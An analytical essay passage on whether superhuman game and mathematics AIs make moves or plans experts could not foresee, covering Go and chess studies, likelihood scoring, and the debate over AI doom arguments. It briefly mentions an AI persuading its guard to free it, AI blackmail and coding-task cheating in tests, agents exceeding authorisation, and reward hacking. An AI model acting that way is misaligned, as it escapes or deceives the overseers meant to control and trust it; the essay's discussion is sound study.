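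But a move can rank low in such a model and still be one that experts would think of. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) describes expert moves that fell outside a network's top 40, although another expert would almost always have guessed them in 40 tries. One reason is that experts calculate. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), adding a small search to a network trained on human games made it better at predicting human moves in both chess and Go. Carlson similarly found that giving the model Stockfish's evaluations raised its accuracy in predicting the strongest online chess players' moves in fast games from 60.1% to 66.1%. A network without search will therefore label as surprising some moves that experts would have worked out.

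A model can also make the opposite mistake. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) discusses "invisible moves", which people tend to overlook, and a human bias towards advancing pieces rather than retreating them. An earlier version of Maia showed most of the human biases in the study, but it avoided backward moves no more than Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero. So it might highly rank a retreat that a human player would never notice.

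The training data can be misleading too. Carlson found that engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76–98% of his raw data on players rated above 3000. A model trained on those games would treat computer moves as human ones.

The best test would probably use a model for every position and a panel for a random subset. Panel members would write down their five candidates before seeing the program's move. If the model and the panel often disagreed about which moves were surprising, the test should rely on the panel's answers, because the claim is about people.

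### Three rival explanations

The program might surprise people for reasons other than its strength, or hardly surprise them at all. A test is useful only if these possibilities lead to different predictions.

Superhuman play may be the best human play with the mistakes removed. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1000. When it nearly always chose the move it rated most probable, it played at a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Suppose each of 100 players finds the best move 40% of the time, and their mistakes are scattered over many other moves. The best move is then almost always the most popular one, so a program that copies the most popular move will almost always play it. However, a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

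*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two other ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. It can rely on each person for the subjects that person knows best, or combine facts that no single person knew together. In each case the model does better by using what people already know. A program that only took a majority vote would always play the most popular human move, so none of its moves would fall outside the human top five.

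Novelty may come from learning without human games, whatever the program's strength. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gives a similar account in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. In his account, a program playing itself constantly tries new strategies and keeps those that work, so millions of "micro discoveries" can add up to ideas people don't have. If learning without human games is the main cause, a self-taught program should surprise people more often than an equally strong program that learned from human games.

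Some evidence from chess counts against a simple version of this idea. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that strong versions of the self-taught engine Leela matched human moves up to 46% of the time, more than any version of Stockfish, whose evaluation formula had long relied on human concepts. But Leela and Stockfish also search differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human teaching.

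Odd moves may be side effects of how a particular program works, like AlphaGo's tendency to give up points when ahead. If so, we would not expect an equally strong program with a different design to choose the same moves, and an independent judge would usually find them no better than the moves humans would choose.

| Explanation | Good moves outside the human top five | Equally strong programs with and without human games | Equally strong programs with different designs |
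|---|---|---|---|
| Greater strength | More common as programs get stronger | Similar rates | Often choose the same odd moves |
| Fewer errors | No more common than among top players | Similar, low rates | Agree mostly on moves people already consider |
| No human teachers | Common only in self-taught programs | Higher rate without human games | Similar rates if both are self-taught |
| Quirks of the algorithm | Rare, because most odd moves are not better | Depends on the design | Choose different odd moves |

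More than one explanation may be partly right. To separate strength from training, researchers could compare a weaker and a stronger program trained on human games with self-taught programs of the same two strengths. Training a superhuman Go program on human games alone may be impossible, since it would need some other way to surpass the players it learned from. Researchers could instead run the comparison at club level, with club players as the panel. The result would show whether strength or training matters more at that level, but not what happens beyond the level of the best professionals.

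### Scoring a result

Suppose the researchers test 200 independent positions, and 30 of the program's good moves fall outside the human top five. The figures in this example are invented. Supporters of "greater strength" had predicted a share of 20%, and supporters of "fewer errors" had predicted 8%. The likelihood ratio between them is

$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.08}\right)^{30}\times\left(\frac{0.80}{0.92}\right)^{170}\approx 42$$

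Each move outside the top five multiplies the odds in favour of "greater strength" by 2.5, and each of the other 170 moves multiplies them by about 0.87. The result would have favoured "fewer errors" if 26 or fewer moves had been outside the top five.

We can also add a vague hypothesis, on which the program will surprise people to some extent and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. There are 201 possible counts, from 0 to 200, so each has a probability of 1/201, or about 0.5%. The table also gives the *surprisal*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better, and a difference of one bit means a factor of two in that probability.

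| Hypothesis | Probability of exactly 30 in 200 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 6.1 bits |
| Any share | 0.50% | 7.7 bits |
| 8% | 0.035% | 11.5 bits |

The vague hypothesis does about a third as well as the specific one and 14 times as well as the rival. Its supporters lose some credit for being vague but keep the rest because they did not rule out what happened. This seems a fair way to treat someone who predicted before 2016 only that strong programs would play surprising moves.

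A specific hypothesis can do better or worse than a vague one, depending on the result. If 40 moves had been surprising, exactly the predicted 20%, the evidence would have favored the specific hypothesis by 14 to 1, but if 60 had been, it would have favored the vague one by about 23 to 1.

The 42 to 1 ratio favors the 20% forecast over its rival, but it doesn't show that the forecast was accurate. The observed share was 15%, and a true rate of 20% would give about a 4% chance of 30 or fewer. The rival forecast of 8% did much worse, since a true rate of 8% would give less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of 30 or more.

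The ratio also depends heavily on the rival hypothesis's forecast. If "fewer errors" had predicted 4.7%, the rate for strong human chess players, the same result would have favoured "greater strength" by more than 800,000 to 1. Someone who wanted to win the argument could give the other side an absurdly low forecast, so the supporters of each hypothesis should write their own.

Moves from the same game aren't independent either, because one unusual plan can produce several odd moves in a row. If 200 moves from a few games carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the ratio would fall from 42 to about 2.5.

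### Games with little human theory

With new games, the test can be run before anyone has learned from a program. In the closest existing study, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues built 121 two-player board games in which players place pieces on a grid, usually to make a line. In some, a player who completes a line loses. In one experiment, 302 people played 40 of these games and tic-tac-toe, one round each, and made 9,892 moves. Another 314 people looked at 249 positions from those matches and assigned probabilities to the possible next moves.

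Collins and colleagues could also estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games, so it might be possible to judge individual moves by exact calculation. Someone could now publish a forecast, have a strong program choose a move in each of the 249 positions, and compare the program's choices with the human predictions. The top-five threshold would have to be smaller on small boards, where five squares may cover most of the options.

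Collins and colleagues already have a hint of the result, because their model of an expert player, which looks about five moves ahead, sometimes favoured strong moves that were counter-intuitive to beginners. But this supports only the easier version of the claim, in which a strong player surprises a weaker one, as when Kasparov surprises Yudkowsky. Testing the harder version would mean paying people to practise a new game for months without computer help. The game could be one of the 484 invented by study participants and described in *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), although many of these may be too simple to reward months of practice.

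One advantage of altered chess is that grandmasters can play it well immediately. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports games that AlphaZero played under changed rules, including a ban on castling. Kramnik writes there that he had expected the ban to help White somewhat, and that AlphaZero's games confirmed this, though the difference was not large. A new study should test this kind of expectation, but record it before the games. Kramnik also says that endgame patterns stay the same without castling, so a test should sample positions from the opening, where players have less theory to rely on.

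*The Othello AI Arena* (2025) changes the boards and rules of Othello. Under one rule, a player with fewer pieces can take several turns in a row. An experienced board-game player who tried it said that, when the rules might have changed, the first game was for trying out moves rather than for winning. Panel members' early moves may also be only experiments, so researchers should ask them which moves they think are best.

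Two recent programs play games that have strong human players but far less published theory than chess or Go. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduces Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a war game with hidden pieces. It beat the game's most decorated player with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained without human data to play an online strategy game. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

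Both games hide information from the players, so they are poor places to test this claim. A good player has to bluff and vary their choices so that opponents can't predict them. Even experts who understand the strategy perfectly will fail to predict some moves, and there may be no single best move for a judge to identify. A forecast about broad strategies, such as how often the program attacks early, would work better than one about individual moves.

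None of these studies combines an advance forecast of the program's moves with an expert panel and an independent judge.

### Experts who have learned from engines

A panel of Go professionals today would include people who have studied with superhuman programs for years. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human players' moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Silver says that players now consider the idea behind move 37 reasonable. Today's professionals might put move 37 on their lists, and the test would then wrongly suggest that the move had never been surprising.

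This bias works against the claim, so a high rate of surprise among today's professionals would be stronger evidence than it looks, but a low rate would be hard to interpret. Researchers could replace the panel with a model of older play. Carlson used a KataGo network that imitates human players of a chosen rank and period, and it could be set to imitate professionals of 2015. That would help identify unpredicted moves, and perhaps unconsidered ones, but it wouldn't show whether a professional of 2015 would have understood a move after seeing it.

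Researchers may also be able to find people who haven't used the programs. *Computers and chess masters* describes research on Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new software. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. A group like that could have served as a panel in 2017, but would be hard to find now. For a new game, the researchers can withhold the program until the panel has finished.

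Players might also have found many of the "computer" moves by themselves. Carlson compared professional Go games from 2014–15 and 2025. Using KataGo's search reduced his measure of error in predicting the players' moves by similar amounts in both periods, 1.8% and 2.2%, but barely helped to predict amateurs' moves. He takes this as evidence that professionals were already using calculation to find moves the search rates highly before they had such programs. If so, a professional who plays an engine's move didn't necessarily learn it from the engine.

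### Who has to miss the move?

Whether a move counts as unrecognised depends on who judges it, how long they have and whether they can see the program's calculations, so the forecast has to specify all three. For example, someone could check the forecast that "most 9-dan professionals will still rate the move a mistake after ten minutes without a computer".

General verdicts from great players are not enough for a fair test. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie as saying, after he lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, that not one human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". The remark shows how impressed he was, but not which moves he failed to understand.

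The choice of judge matters just as much, because a judge no stronger than the program may make the same mistakes and rate bad moves as brilliant. This problem is worst for unrecognised moves, where the judge's rating is the only evidence against the experts' view that the move is bad. The problem does not arise where a computer can solve the game completely, as Thompson's endgame tables did for chess positions with only a few pieces. For a game as large as Go, the best available substitute is agreement between programs that learned separately and work differently. If their ratings differ on a move that the experts reject, the researchers should leave it unclassified and report how many such moves there were.

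## What would a confirmed prediction say about anticipating AI plans outside games?

In 2016, Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was regularly making good moves that professionals had not considered, far more often than another professional would, and he drew a conclusion about much more than Go. He wrote that Go leaves less room for baffling moves than the real world does, because its laws are rigid and people know all of them. Where people don't fully know the rules, he expected "even more magic" from superhuman reasoning. It would find solutions better than any we could imagine, and we could not foresee how they worked even if someone told us exactly what the AI would do.

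His example was a person guarding an AI confined to a computer. The AI's moves are the things it says to persuade the guard to let it out. People understand brains much less well than they understand Go, so he expected those moves to look far more like magic than AlphaGo's did.

This argument starts from what happened in Go, then assumes that people foresee less when they know less about how a domain works, and that a more capable AI would have the knowledge they lack. A successful test in Go would support the claim about Go but neither assumption.

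A confirmed prediction should therefore change a careful reader's view only a little. Take the hypothesis that AI systems that outperform people outside games will usually do so with plans experts had not considered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Go program has a 90% chance of passing the test if this hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The second number is high because game programs have a long record of surprising experts. A reader who starts out thinking the hypothesis is 50% likely should then move to 60% after a pass, but to 20% after a failure. The failure would matter more because if people could foresee a superhuman program's moves even in Go, that would be strong evidence against the wider hypothesis.

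### Is almost every real problem a rich domain?

Arbital justifies extending the argument from games to the real world by claiming that almost all real-world problems are rich domains, or may be for all we know, because most things are connected to many others. Since "almost all" and "may be" are vague, Arbital also says we should give any superintelligence at least a 1/3 probability of being cognitively uncontainable. The exception is a superintelligence whose options are no more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory.

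This is more definite than most statements of the idea, but it is hard to prove wrong. Nobody has a set of superintelligences to test, and a minimum of 1/3 being uncontainable would still allow people to contain most of them. The claim is also easy to satisfy outside games, because we already cannot list every possible strategy of a rival company or a competent burglar, even though the one they use may be ordinary.

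In 2015, Yudkowsky wrote more cautiously that there is "some sense" in which richer domains seem likely to make agents less containable. The options a system can search also matter. AlphaGo ran on real computers connected to the real world, but it chose only among legal Go moves. An AI agent that can browse the internet and send messages has many more options, even if it is no smarter.

### What games supply that most tasks do not

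AlphaGo could calculate the exact consequences of a move because it had the rules. It could also practise quickly and safely by playing millions of games against itself, and every game ended in a clear win or loss. Someone trying to turn round a failing company has none of these advantages. Each attempt takes months, and the company may not survive a bad one.

Not knowing the rules therefore limits the AI as well as the people watching it. Even a genius in the eleventh century probably could not have designed Yudkowsky's air conditioner, because it took centuries of later experiments to learn how heat and pressure behave. An AI could know things we don't if it had run experiments we hadn't, or had combined published facts that no one person knew in full. If it knows no more than we do about a domain, it may have to rely on methods that have worked before, which are the easiest to foresee.

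Predicting the result also requires knowing the AI's goal. In his 2016 post, Yudkowsky discussed a *paperclip maximizer*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If we think of a plan for making paperclips, we should doubt that the AI will follow exactly that plan. But we should expect it to make at least as many paperclips as the plan would, unless the plan has a flaw we missed. This is Vingean uncertainty applied outside games, and it works because we know the AI's goal.

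Yudkowsky and Soares drop that condition in their 2025 book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote a passage that calls the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict". If that is right, greater skill does not make the result any easier to foresee. Imagine a chess master who gets the result he wants 95% of the time, but who may have a secret bet on losing. If we think he is equally likely to want a win or a loss, his chance of winning is

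$$0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.05=0.5$$

It would still be 0.5 if he always got what he wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that powerful AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their own goals. To predict this without knowing the goals, they need a claim about what nearly all goals have in common, such as Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would seek resources. AlphaGo is no evidence for such a claim, because it had only one goal, which DeepMind chose.

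Barnett and colleagues think AI goals are easier to predict than this. Training adjusts all of a network's parameters directly, which they compare to how a person learns during a lifetime. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will probably condemn it too. Yudkowsky and Soares cite disturbing AI behaviour, such as blackmail in a test scenario and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues point out that people behave in these ways too, and think this supports a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

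An AI could have human motives and still make plans that no human would think of. The 2016 version of AlphaGo began by imitating people, and then search led it to moves they rarely play. The theory of human drives also fits almost any bad behaviour by an AI, because people have done almost every bad thing an AI could do. To test the two theories against each other, their supporters would have to name behaviour that one predicts and the other makes unlikely.

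### The charge that nothing could refute the argument

Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain results afterwards and never risk a clear prediction. They write that the two didn't anticipate today's language models or expect such capable systems to be so easy to make friendly, yet always found their theory compatible with what happened. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the dispute, since they wrote the essay to answer critics who say their own work will destroy the world. But they ask only that the theory make testable predictions about earlier systems, and don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before they believe in one.

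Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly chatbots are weak evidence of what AI systems would do with more power, because companies train them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since the cookies might be poisoned. The comparison is only partly fair. We trust the coworker because we know a great deal about people, including how rarely they poison each other. We have much less experience with AI systems, and none with systems powerful enough to get away with harming us.

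A defender can also reply that whether a claim is testable depends on its rival. A pessimist who said in 2010 that general, agent-like AI was coming made a risky prediction compared with someone who thought AI would remain a set of narrow tools. But an optimist who also expected such AI, and thought it would turn out well, may have predicted the same things as the pessimist about the years before it became powerful. If so, the likelihood ratio between their views stays at 1 whatever happens in those years, and the optimist's view is as untested as the pessimist's.

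The main disagreement is about whether we can learn about stronger AIs from weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers must get their solutions right before an AI becomes too powerful to correct, but can't test them beforehand on an AI that powerful. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs, like Microsoft, are hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They think people will find and fix problems in AIs during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

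The claim about foreseeing plans is easier to test than the claim about extinction, because researchers can test it before a superintelligence exists. If it is right, experts who list every approach they think might work should miss the successful one more often as AI systems improve.

### A test case in mathematics

Mathematics lies between Go and the open-ended settings Yudkowsky had in mind. It has exact rules and a clear goal, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But it has no short list of legal moves, and a solution may come from any branch of the subject.

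The best-documented case is the *unit distance problem*, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you place $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? Erdős used a square grid. Many grid points can lie at the same distance from a given point, because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². He chose a distance that occurs often and rescaled the grid to make it 1. This gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen for every arrangement.

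In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs for a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, so the conjecture is false. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof in which $\varepsilon$ can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. However small, a fixed gain in the exponent eventually exceeds one that shrinks to zero. The nine mathematicians also each wrote about how the proof compared with what they would have expected.

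Their comments make it possible to consider separately whether people could have foreseen the result, the kind of plan and the exact steps.

### Could people foresee the result?

Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, so they would have predicted the wrong result. W. T. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. In a game, we know the stronger player is trying to win. But a mathematician who trusted the model completely could have predicted only that it would settle the question, not which way.

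Few people would have trusted it that far. In April, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had put this one on a list of the ten best. He recalls expecting AI to make progress on at least a couple of them eventually, but not within a month.

In summer 2026, it was still safer to predict that a model would fail on a hard problem chosen in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, which Bloom had picked as the most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled two, and the other four settled none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra settled five, at a total cost of over $220,000.

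That forecast soon became less safe. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came in a single OpenAI release, from a newer model that had tried about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from that model, or about 9% of the problems tried, and OpenAI claimed 63% of those results as full solutions. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Selection may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

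Some of these results may turn out to be wrong. Leech and colleagues note that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. People can predict success rates for a model they have tested, but the rates change within months when a new model arrives.

### Could people foresee the kind of plan?

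A mathematician can generalise Erdős's grid by treating its points as numbers of the form $a+bi$ and replacing these with a richer number system. Will Sawin explains in Alon and colleagues' commentary why this looks hopeless. The natural approach is to fix one system and take larger and larger regions of it, but this gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system you choose. OpenAI's model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used a sequence of ever more complicated systems.

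Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity, and had thought of letting the complexity grow. But he found that prospect "very scary", because such attempts take a long time and often fail. So at least one expert had considered the kind of plan that worked and dropped it, much as professionals knew the early 3-3 invasion and rejected it. Gowers had not considered the plan, because he had never thought of looking for a counterexample.

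Daniel Litt quickly convinced himself that the AI's proof was correct and called it clever and natural. Arul Shankar thought it was very "human", though extremely ingenious. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the AI's counterexample, but they would have had no particular reason to look.

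Gowers proposes measuring how far a proof is from what experts would find themselves. His measure is the number of bits in the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct it. His first hint for this problem is to look for a counterexample, and his second is to generalise Erdős's construction. The third, which Sawin suggested, is to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes involved small. More hints might be necessary, but Gowers thinks the total would be fairly short.

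Gowers argues that the first hint is worth more than one bit, even though it has only two possible values, because experts were so sure of the other answer. If they gave a counterexample a probability of 5%, for instance, the surprisal would be −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. For AI plans in general, this measure would be more informative than asking whether experts were surprised, since a plan that needs one short hint is much easier to anticipate than one that needs twenty.

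*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second AI system, a group of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, later arrived at the central idea of the unit distance proof after 15 rounds of exploration. If separate systems converge on a plan, the plan is probably not just a quirk of one of them, and people could use one system to help anticipate another. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran their system, which may have influenced how they set it up, and both systems had learned from much the same mathematical literature.

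Other recent results also owe a lot to known ideas. OpenAI published ten more results in August 2026, and specialists traced key ideas in two of them to earlier papers, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One, on packing balls in spaces with many dimensions, relied on an argument from a 2016 paper. The other combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019 to answer an old question about groups. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups, was stunned by that result at first, but found it less novel when he read it as he would a colleague's work.

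Astra solved five problems for Adamczewski and Bloom, and the solutions seem to differ in how much is new. At least two use elementary methods, and the proof of a conjecture from 1962 is "surprisingly short and elegant". The solution to the most difficult problem may contain more that is new, but nobody has yet worked out how it relates to earlier research. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a significant new idea.

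There are two reasons not to conclude that AI plans will always look familiar. One is hindsight, since, as Tsimerman himself says, it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious. The other is that AI systems work through long lists of problems, and the ones they solve first are probably those where people had missed something close to known methods, while harder problems may need stranger ideas.

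There is less evidence about algorithms. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by a process modelled on evolution. Four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, and it slightly improved on the best known results for 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). We can't tell from this success rate whether experts would have thought of AlphaEvolve's methods.

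Mathematicians were also quick to learn from the unit distance proof, though its kind of plan had surprised them in May. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that they used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. Four of them, including Bloom, later disproved a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

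### Could people foresee the exact steps?

Nobody seems to have come close to this, and it may not matter much. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra several times on the same problems, which shows how much its steps vary between runs. Their counts of distinct arguments come from a first look at the proofs.

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
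| Networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |

After one successful run on the second problem, an observer could have predicted that the next run would also end in a disproof, but not which argument it would use, even by watching a copy of the system.

The original unit distance proof also had some unnecessary steps. It controlled the behaviour of many primes where one would have been enough, and it used a more awkward family of number systems than it needed. Alon and colleagues could not find a clear reason for that choice of number systems in the model's written reasoning. These choices were hard to foresee because the model could have chosen differently and still succeeded, but someone who wants to anticipate an AI's plan usually doesn't need to know such details.

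Reading that written reasoning is another way to anticipate a plan, one that Lee did not have because AlphaGo produced no such record. Shankar saw that most of the reasoning was about finding a counterexample, and that the model worked methodically once it had reached the crucial idea. A reader could have known the direction of the plan well before the proof was finished, without having to predict it from the problem alone. But Gowers cautions that much of the model's thinking may not appear in the steps it writes down.

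### Plans that nobody can check in advance

Lean can confirm that a proof works before anyone understands it, as Thompson's tables did for chess endings. Most plans outside mathematics have no such check. If an AI proposed an odd strategy for a business, the owners could judge it only by their own understanding or by trying it. Yudkowsky claims that people would not understand a plan even when they saw it. That claim matters most in cases like this, and the mathematical results can't test it.

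During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. This general type of behaviour was familiar from older warnings about machines pursuing goals in unwanted ways. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues had also named reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers did not intend) among the most plausible risks. Developers can learn from such a forecast what to guard against, but not how often it will happen or which weakness a system will use.

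Existing projects could measure foresight with a small change. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published. Thirty referees judged 39 submissions on novelty, among other things, without knowing who or what had written them. Before any AI starts work, the organisers could also ask other experts to list the approaches they would try. Researchers could do the same for agents by having managers list possible strategies before an AI runs a simulated company.

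Lists like these could help to check a prediction Gowers made in May 2026. He expects AI systems will soon solve many problems that people will find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. He did not say how many or how soon.
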